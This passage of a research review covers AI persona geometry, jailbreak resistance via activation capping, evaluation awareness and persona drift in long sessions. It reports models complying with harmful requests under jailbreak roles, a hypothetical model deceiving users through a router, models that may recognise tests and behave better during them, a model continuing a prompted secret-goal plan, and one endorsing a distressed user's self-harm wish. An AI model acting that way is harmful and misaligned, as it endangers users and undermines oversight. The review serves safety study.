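Steering models along this direction changes their behaviour. Without steering, Qwen would accept the role of an economist but still say that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When steered further, models often became mystical and theatrical. Steering towards the Assistant made models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful character, which succeeded 65–89% of the time without steering.

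The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the role-play that the post-trained version had written, and the main components were nearly identical. This shows that a base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads them. A second test didn't rely on text from the post-trained model. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the Assistant out of helpful human professionals and later added the fact that it is an AI.

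The main direction of variation between roles depends on which roles researchers choose. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 75 social roles, ranging from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The main direction across these roles ran from individuals to large institutions and accounted for 53% of the variation in Qwen3-8B. It overlapped only weakly with the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of 0.23, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. The Assistant Axis is therefore a real and useful direction, but it isn't the only natural scale on which models arrange characters.

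### Which conversations move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether three models would keep to the default Assistant in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three different simulated users. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations. All three moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness, even though the simulated users had not tried to jailbreak them.

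Models moved furthest from the Assistant end when users asked them to reflect on their own nature, describe what their experience feels like, or write in a particular voice, or when users disclosed something painful. They stayed near it when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on its position a turn earlier, so a model that has drifted from the Assistant may be able to return. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to the Assistant's range, and it then refused half the time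 to explain how to get a fake passport.

Some of this movement may reflect the subject of the conversation more than a change in the Assistant's character. A reply about grief, for example, could look less like a consultant's report whoever gives it. Differences in subject largely cancelled out when the researchers extracted the axis, because every role answered the same questions, but they didn't cancel out in the conversations.

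But the movement does matter for safety. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen different roles in a first turn, then sent it harmful requests. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. After replies further away, the risk of a harmful one depended on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen complied with harmful requests more often as the demon.

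### Holding activations in range

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the Assistant with a method they call activation capping. At each token, it adjusts the activations h in a layer by the rule

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis with its length set to 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h lie towards the Assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed for that measurement. If τ is 10 and the measurement is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the measurement is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v, which raises the measurement to 10. Ordinary steering shifts the activations by the same amount in every reply, while capping changes them only when ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ.

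The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded during role-play and default behaviour. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

If a jailbreak works 65–89% of the time, a 60% cut still leaves it producing harmful replies 26–36% of the time. The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings.

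The researchers then replayed several conversations that had gone badly, this time with capping. In one of the original conversations, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to spend time with other people. Because the replay reused the user's original messages, we can't tell how the user would have responded to the better advice. The study also didn't include real users, models with reasoning switched on, or any of the strongest models of its time.

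Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant, and their results support this for three open models. Capping protects only the default character, so a developer who has assigned the role of a pirate or a stern examiner would need a way to keep the model in that character's part of the space.

### Which texts does the Assistant recognise as its own?

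Even when a model is playing someone else, the Assistant may remain its point of comparison. To test this, Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. G. then asked the model, as each persona and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written each summary, and recorded the probability that it would claim to have done so for each pairing of writer and judge.

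Each persona was more likely than any other to claim the texts it had written. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05. Other pairs were asymmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30.

A persona's distance from the Assistant explains most of the variation in how often the Assistant claimed that persona's texts as its own. G. measured this distance as how far a system prompt such as "You are a pirate" moved the model's average activations from their position under the Assistant. The Assistant claimed a persona's texts less often the further the persona lay from it, with a correlation of −0.88 in an early layer and between −0.74 and −0.88 throughout the network.

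Distance works much less well when another character is judging. One might expect a pirate to ask whether a text sounds more like a pirate or more like the dragon that wrote it. For distinctive characters such as pirates and dragons, that comparison predicted nothing. A comparison with the Assistant worked much better:

advantage = H(text, Assistant) − H(text, judge)

H is the model's average uncertainty about each next token while it reads a text in a given persona. If a text is much more predictable in the pirate persona than in the Assistant persona, the pirate tends to claim it as its own. This would explain why the pirate claims the dragon's summaries, since both personas write in ways the Assistant wouldn't.

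G. also replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the 22 other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best references out of 23. For judges similar to the Assistant, it was among the worst, and the base model was no better.

G. interprets this as a Bayesian test in which the pirate persona compares two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "someone else did", with the Assistant standing in for "someone else". The log-odds would then depend on how much better the pirate persona predicts the text than the Assistant does. G. suggests that the Assistant has this role because a persona prompt moves the model away from it, so it is the one alternative that a model can reach from any character.

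The evidence for this reading is correlational. Nobody has found the circuit that makes the comparison or altered the model's representation of the Assistant to see whether the pirate's judgements change. By steering a direction related to uncertainty, G. could make the model claim or disown almost any summary. This shows that uncertainty affects the judgements, but not that the Assistant is the reference. G.'s predictions for personas left out of the fit had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with their actual judgements.

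The geometric explanation is also weaker than it looks, because researchers chose to measure personas from the Assistant and could have measured them from the librarian instead. If G. is still right, an assigned persona never fully replaces the default one, which would remain available as the obvious alternative.

### Behaviour that no character would show

Replies that don't sound like anyone are hard to explain with the persona selection model. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its hidden reasoning confirmed the sum, but its reply began by calling the sum incorrect, then reversed this in the next sentence and apologised for the confusion. People rarely contradict themselves like this about simple arithmetic.

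Marks and colleagues suggest that the model has learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. This conflict might make the model portray the Assistant unconvincingly. The explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because any odd reply can be attributed to a poor portrayal. It would help to find the two supposed beliefs inside the model and show that removing one stops the contradiction.

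A more serious possibility is that some goals belong to no character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. Between them is a "router", a simple mechanism that selects which character to run.

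In one example of a router, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, a search for signs of a dishonest character would find nothing, because Bob would be telling the truth even though the system as a whole would be deceiving its user.

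Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed on heads and a harmful one if it landed on tails. They ended the text just before the result and had the model continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model usually gave the two about equal probability. This could be because the underlying model, or "shoggoth", has preferences like the Assistant's, or because Assistant traits leak into the model's portrayal of the user. In most other text outside the chat format, post-trained models behave much like base models, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view.

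Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence decides between these views. They expect much more post-training could teach models goals that don't come from any character, though they saw no sign in 2025 that their account was becoming less useful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical post from 2026, criticises them for listing half a dozen hypotheses in what looks like free association. That is a little harsh, because they say openly that the question is unsettled. Still, a result is weaker evidence for any one of these views if it also fits the others.

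Evidence from inside models may also overstate how much a post-trained model relies on features it learned from human text. Researchers find those features easier to interpret than any unfamiliar ones that post-training created. Marks and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. One study found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but a method that mostly detects familiar features would give a low figure even if post-training had created many new ones.

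### A character with missing parts

A different objection is that post-training may have selected an incompletely defined character. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers asked models to play an AI assistant before any such assistant existed. Developers specified the assistant's manners but left most of its character undefined. The training text contained plenty of people and fictional robots to imitate, but no record of what a helpful chatbot wants or is like when nobody is asking it for help.

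Telling the model that the Assistant is a language model gives it very little information about how the Assistant behaves, because a language model can produce text in almost any character. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist advises developers not to make the Assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because this description is circular.

Some odd behaviour looks like a model filling in missing details about the character it is playing. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training taught it this goal.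 The model seems instead to have supplied the most familiar secret goal for an AI character.

Marks and colleagues largely accept the problem and propose defining the character more fully. They recommend training models on stories about admirable AI systems, especially ones with traits that human characters rarely have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on. In the log-odds picture, this raises the prior of one particular Assistant relative to many vaguely defined alternatives.

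Experience might also settle some of what training leaves open. *role playing vs self modelling*, another response from 2026, argues that the Assistant differs from a role such as John F. Kennedy because the model keeps encountering evidence that it is the Assistant. A model that believes it is Kennedy will soon notice contrary evidence, such as its ability to write in every common programming language, while one that believes it is an AI assistant will encounter the users, code interpreters and memory files it should expect. Each of these adds a little evidence for the Assistant, which may be one reason routine technical questions brought Qwen back from its role as a broker.

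This argument suggests that models with a better understanding of their situation should have steadier default characters. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports the opposite impression, that older chat models were strikingly uniform and that assistants have become less coherent as they have become more capable.

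## Does the inference become more accurate and more stable with scale?

nostalgebraist's impression covers several years in which chat models grew, learned from new data and went through new kinds of post-training. It can't tell us which of these changes made assistants less coherent. Size is the easiest one to study, because companies often release several sizes of a model together.

A model could get better at reading context in three ways. It could guess a writer's mood or age correctly more often, revise its guess by a more suitable amount when new evidence arrives, or rely less on details that carry no information, such as a blank line in the prompt. Improvement in one doesn't guarantee improvement in the others, since a model that calls every email angry is stable but often wrong.

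### Guessing the hidden property

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters infer personal attributes, such as age and location, from 525 synthetic conversations. The larger model did better within both the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Llama-2-13B did much worse than several smaller models, possibly because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion. Gemma-4-12B beat Qwen3-14B, but I'd discount that result a little because Gemma-4-12B also graded the free-text answers, including its own.

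In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) compared how well seven models identify emotion in short texts written in the style of Reddit comments. Each text was labelled with one of six basic emotions or "neutral", so guessing would be right 14% of the time. They asked each post-trained model to name the emotion, and also trained probes on the final layer of the post-trained and base versions.

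| Model | Asked directly | Probe, post-trained version | Probe, base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 81% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 74% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 77% | 76% |

From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy at identifying emotions rose by 28 points when the researchers asked the model directly, but by only 9 points when they used a probe. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be in reporting the emotion, which the smallest model already represented fairly well. This means a chatbot may respond to a user's mood even when it can't name that mood.

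The labels came from Qwen3-32B, which also wrote or rewrote some of the texts. The scores therefore measure agreement with a larger Qwen model, and large Qwen models may agree for reasons unrelated to emotion. This can't fully explain the improvement with size, because the Llama models' direct answers also improved, from 58% at 1B to 77% at 8B.

Size may matter more when the clues are indirect. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a small urn stands by a man's photo. Probes on six models separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly, even at 1 billion parameters, so larger models could not do better. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder. The probes scored 4.6–6.7% lower on these scenes than on texts that named the feeling for the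 1B models, and 1.1–1.9% lower for the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The two sets of texts also came from different writers, so the missing emotion words may not account for the whole drop.

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared much larger models, the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. For each of 5,000 described situations, each model assigned probabilities to 135 emotion words. If a model tended to give "joy" a high probability whenever it gave "optimism" one, but not the reverse, the researchers placed optimism under joy in a tree. The larger models' trees were deeper and more like the ones psychologists draw.

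A richer tree doesn't show that a model is right more often, and Okawa and colleagues report accuracy only for the 405B model. It chose the exact emotion word 15.2% of the time and the correct group, out of six broad ones, 87.1% of the time. Even at that size, the model's answers could reflect a stereotype: it mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as "frustration" when the prompt presented the answer as coming from a physically disabled person.

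### Telling a test from real use

A model may also infer what situation it is in, for example whether a message comes from a real user or a researcher testing it. Safety researchers care about this because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that models' ability to tell test prompts from real ones follows a power law, rising smoothly with size from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured it with probes, scored by the chance of ranking a test prompt and a real one in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. But only Gemma 3 supplied more than two sizes, and its largest model didn't fit the trend. They also left Qwen 2.5, whose scores did not rise with size, out of the main analysis, citing signs that it had seen benchmark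 data in training.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, re-examined the power law with more sizes per family and found that it did not hold. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the score rose to 0.79 at 3B, fell to 0.69 at 7B and was 0.73 at 32B. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2B to 0.66 at 9B and 0.59 at 27B. The Gemma models ranked in the same order when asked directly, answering 77%, 61% and 51% of questions correctly. Manek also found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test questions.

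With 400 questions, chance could move any of these scores by about 0.05, so the smaller changes in Qwen's scores mean little. Gemma's decline is too large to explain by chance, but it could still depend on the single wording Manek used to ask the models.

In the larger Qwen models, the probe worked best at the start of the network. In the 14B model, the best layer was the first of 48, and Manek recorded the activations before that layer's attention step, when the network has not yet combined information from different tokens. A probe at that point can detect only which tokens the prompt contains. I think vocabulary is a more likely explanation than Manek's suggestion that large models may represent the whole situation early and more abstractly. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether any model understands that it is being tested.

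### Updating by the right amount

In the coin-flip experiments described earlier, researchers knew the correct answer. For ordinary sentences they don't, but they can check whether a model's changes of mind agree with its own probabilities. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

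One of their examples is a conversation about literature that continues "My favourite author is". Suppose a model gives Jane Austen half the probability it gives Shakespeare, so the prior odds are 0.5. The speaker then says they prefer social observers. To get the likelihood ratio, the researchers state the favourite author first and measure the probability of the remark that follows. If the remark is six times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, the odds should rise to 0.5 × 6 = 3.

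In log-odds, the model should move from −0.69 to 1.10, an expected update of 1.79. If it instead gives the two authors equal probability, its log-odds are 0 and the observed update is 0.69. That is in the right direction but only 39% of the expected size.

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates:

BCC = Corr(log likelihood ratio, log posterior odds − log prior odds)

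Imran and colleagues computed this correlation over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. Correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model whose updates were always 39% of the expected size would still score a perfect 1. They therefore also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which is 1 for an exact Bayesian. The table gives both measures for a small and a large base model from each family.

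| Family and sizes | Coefficient, small | Coefficient, large | Slope, small | Slope, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14B and 1.6B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, 0.21B and 12B | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Falcon 3, 1.7B and 10B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3, 1.2B and 8B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1B and 15B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every model family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91. It also rose with scores on four of six capability tests, including mathematics and general knowledge. Its link with scores on the other two, one of which measures instruction following, was not statistically significant.

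The Pythia models are the best evidence that size itself matters, because their developers trained every size on the same data. An earlier comparison by Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Imran and colleagues suspect that the error-based measure used there penalised the more confident model.

A coherent model can still be wrong. One that greatly overestimates how strongly a taste for miso soup indicates an Asian user will score well if it applies that belief consistently. None of the models in the table updated even half as much as expected, perhaps partly because the remarks were much less probable than the authors' names. If models also update too little about personas, their characters will be steadier than they should be under Bayes' rule. But the study covers only base models with up to 15 billion parameters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in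 Strategic Play?* (2026) has since applied the coefficient to a post-trained model's beliefs about a hidden identity in a game, which is closer to inferring a role.

Reasoning before answering can matter more than size. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a made-up science problem in which they had to identify one of eight proteins from up to six experiments. The prompt stated every probability needed for the calculation. Without reasoning, all five open models ended up assigning the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. The three that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when they used it. Their weights were the same with and without reasoning, so size can't explain the improvement.

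This result is more about arithmetic than about reading people, because nobody tells a model how often sarcastic people use full stops. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, where each model had to estimate the likelihoods itself. Reasoning again helped all three models, but less than with the proteins. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for about ten questions.

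The same study found that models keep their beliefs consistent mainly when they can see their earlier answers. It asked models for the probabilities of related events, which must follow rules. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the questions came in separate chats, most models broke each rule in more than half of the cases. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. As in the hangman and number-guessing games, the consistency came from the visible text, not from a fixed belief.

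### Priors, learning speed and post-training

A model's resistance to a new persona depends on how improbable the persona is at the start and on how much the model learns from each example. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure these separately by fitting a formula to the probability that a model gives the correct next example after seeing n examples:

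p(correct | n examples) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

Each m is a task or kind of behaviour that the model could be continuing. ρₘ is the prior probability of m, and Pₘ is the probability that m gives to each correct example. K is the learning efficiency, the number of full Bayesian updates that one example is worth. If K is 0.5, the model needs two examples to learn what an ideal reasoner would learn from one.

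Suppose a harmful behaviour has a prior of 1% and gives each example a probability of 0.8, while normal behaviour gives it 0.2. With K = 1, each example multiplies the odds of the harmful behaviour by four, so it becomes more probable than normal behaviour after four examples. If K falls to 0.5, that takes seven examples. If K stays at 1 but post-training cuts the prior tenfold, to 0.1%, it takes five. A much smaller prior therefore adds little protection here, though it adds more under the formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

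Arora and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes on GINC, the synthetic dataset described earlier, and then fine-tuned them on only one of its five sources. After enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior switched abruptly to that source. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the switch, although their knowledge of the sources changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. If real models behave the same way, identical post-training will fix the default character less firmly in a larger model than in a smaller one. But the largest of these networks had 114 million parameters, so this is only a hint. The fitted efficiency K also rose with the length of each example, especially in larger networks.

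Among real models, they compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which isolates the effect of post-training. The post-trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but it still behaved harmfully when given enough examples. This fits the view that training makes the Assistant character likely without removing the other characters a model can adopt.

The formula's terms are easy to interpret, but the interpretation may be wrong, because ordinary curves with no Bayesian meaning fitted about as well as the formula on seven real models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

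An older experiment suggests that examples in the context sway larger models more easily. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models examples with reversed labels, such as a positive review labelled "negative". Larger models were more likely to follow the reversed labels, and some scored well below chance when graded against the true ones. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meaning. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance.

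*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) revisited this with small models and reports that they overrode the labels' ordinary meaning exactly 0% of the time. That figure is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with two labels. On film reviews, however, 52–53% of answers followed the reversed labels, which is close to guessing.

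Post-training can undo the effect of size here. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions made them worse at following reversed labels. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability at every size tested. Developers' training choices therefore partly determine whether a model follows its context, though developers may not notice this effect.

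### Changing the wording or the order

A model that infers well from context should give the same answer to two prompts that carry the same information. Studies conflict on whether larger models do this more consistently.

| Study | What changed in the prompt | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) | Wording | Less sensitive within each model series |
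| *Order Matters* (2025) | Order and choice of examples | Marginally less sensitive, but GPT-5-nano was the most sensitive to order among the small models |
| *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) | Surface form, order and framing | No clear trend in ten models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters |
| *SyPS* (2026) | Social cues that invite flattery | Least sensitive at 70B, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely |

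However, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), an older study by Cao and colleagues (2024) found that the spread of scores across prompts grew slightly with scale, from 0.133 for Llama-2-chat 7B to 0.156 for the 70B model, while average performance improved. The 70B model scored about 55% with its best prompt and 9% with its worst.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure stability. A weak model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25% whatever the wording, so it looks stable. A better model's accuracy can fall further when a prompt is confusing. The spread in accuracy across wordings can therefore grow at first as models improve, and shrink only once they answer nearly every question correctly. Comparing a model's answers to each question across wordings would avoid some of this problem, though a model that always gives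 the same answer would still look stable.

Low sensitivity is also desirable only for changes that carry no information. If someone rewrites a polite complaint as a furious one, a model should change its guess about the writer's mood. These studies mostly measure how well models perform tasks, and I know of none that tests whether larger models keep the same estimate of the writer when a letter is reworded without changing its tone.

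### What else changes with size

Even within one family, models may differ in more than size. Keeman compared a 1B model from Llama 3.2 with an 8B model from Llama 3, and Zhang and Zhong's Llama models also come from two releases. Companies can also give different sizes different post-training, but base models have none. In Zhang and Zhong's final column, the probe's accuracy on base Qwen3 models rose from 69% to 76% with size, so post-training can't have caused that part of the trend.

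Comparisons between companies' models are much weaker evidence about the effect of scale. Claude Opus 4.7 named Kelsey Piper when its competitors mostly didn't, but the models differ in training data, post-training and possibly size. The same is true of the models that needed different numbers of facts about Hitler before changing persona. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the stability of moral judgements during role play depended on the model family and showed no effect of size, which the researchers attributed to post-training.

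A trend with size may also hold in only one generation of models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the smallest models in the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series reacted more to changes in the latter part of a prompt than in the first part, but this difference disappeared or reversed in the larger models. The older GPT-2 and Pythia series showed no such shift, so a study of Pythia alone would have missed it. An assigned persona usually comes at the start of the context, so a pattern like this could affect how well it holds.

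The base Qwen3 results are the closest thing to a controlled measurement of how size affects the inference of tone, but they cover only seven emotion labels chosen by another Qwen model, not sarcasm, formality or impatience. There seems to be no controlled measurement for role, such as a test of how well models that differ only in size work out who is the customer and who is the clerk, or whether an angry sentence is evidence about the user or about the Assistant.

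## Why do personas drift in long conversations?

A system prompt comes at the start of the context, so after a hundred messages it makes up only a small part of what the model is reading. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that chat models can stop following the prompt much sooner. They had two copies of a chat model talk to each other under different instructions. For instance, one might have to reply in French while the other had to be very happy. In each round, they replaced the message to the first copy with a test question about what it does as a tourist in London, then measured a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

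Across 200 conversations with many pairs of instructions, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions much less by the eighth round. It also increasingly followed its partner's instructions, although it had seen only the messages those instructions produced.

Li and colleagues suspected a mechanism they call attention decay. To predict a token, each attention head in a transformer takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to one. If a head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would receive 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. When they plotted one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share instead stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply each time the partner spoke.

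To test the idea, they raised the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but was somewhat less accurate on a general knowledge test. This shows that more attention to an instruction strengthens its effect. But extra attention would probably help even if something else had caused the drift.

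### How researchers measure drift

Li and colleagues' test questions are an early form of a common method. Researchers copy a conversation at some point, ask a question in the copy, and then discard the copy so the question can't affect the rest of the conversation. This method can miss drift, because a model may describe its character correctly after it has partly stopped behaving that way, as the simulated people with ADHD symptoms did. It can also exaggerate drift. A model that has spent all day on Python code may name Python as its favourite language because of the task, even though its character hasn't changed.

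A second method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *SPASM* (2026) describes asking a model the same questions before each turn and measuring how far the embeddings of its answers have moved from those of its first answers. This assumes that rewording an answer barely changes its embedding. Even if that is true, a character who mentions a recent argument when asked about their mood will seem to have drifted, though a real person might answer the same way. A small but important change, such as "I don't eat meat" becoming "I eat meat", may also barely change the embedding.

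Researchers can also score replies with a classifier or with another language model acting as a judge. A classifier that detects a reply's language is reliable but tests only one narrow trait. A judge can assess a whole character, but it may mistake a change of subject for a change of character. For example, a vampire has fewer chances to sound like a vampire when giving a recipe than when answering a question about his past. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement of 0.65 between its judge and a person's ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but a slow drift may be smaller than the differences between two judges.

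### When a coding assistant starts to state preferences

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the default Assistant persona lasts through long coding sessions, in which a model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code, sometimes for hours. Volunteers donated 57 sessions recorded with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the model questions in the copies.

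Their main measure uses five questions about the model as a programmer, such as what its favourite programming language is and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). An answer that begins by denying any personal preferences scores 2 or 3, while one that simply picks Python and praises its instant feedback scores 0. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length:

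drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The test covered 23 models from 10 organisations, using one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the company behind a model nor the model's use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

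The models changed mainly in how readily they claimed preferences and experiences, while their descriptions of what they were changed little. In six models that drifted, the gap averaged 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.61 on the programming questions and 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user. Simple factual questions showed no gap in 21 of 22 models.

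A model can have a small gap because it stayed cautious in both conditions or because it was already claiming preferences after filler. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of about zero for the second reason, scoring about 0.9 in both conditions. The next table uses a larger set of rewordings of the five questions to show how early the gap appeared in four Claude models.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
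|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 0.4, so the later increases may be due to chance. But the drift clearly began within the first few dozen steps of a session that lasted thousands.

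When a session outgrows the model's context, the agent software compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Compaction did not meaningfully restore the original persona in the 57 sessions. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

The results of the larger experiment also depended heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165 according to the main judge, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The combined score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a GPT model was indistinguishable from zero, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifts at all. The differences between models are more certain, because every judge scored Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The open model Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions. In tests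 added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about zero for GPT-6.

Drift caused practical problems in some kinds of work. When told to output one shell command with no introduction or formatting, four older Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Their typical output was also 1.5 to 10 times as long, depending on the model and session. Most models from other companies still complied, though some wrote far more than before. Sonnet 4.6 showed no drift when asked for an exact output, such as a specified line of JSON, and newer models often follow strict formats almost perfectly even after long sessions.

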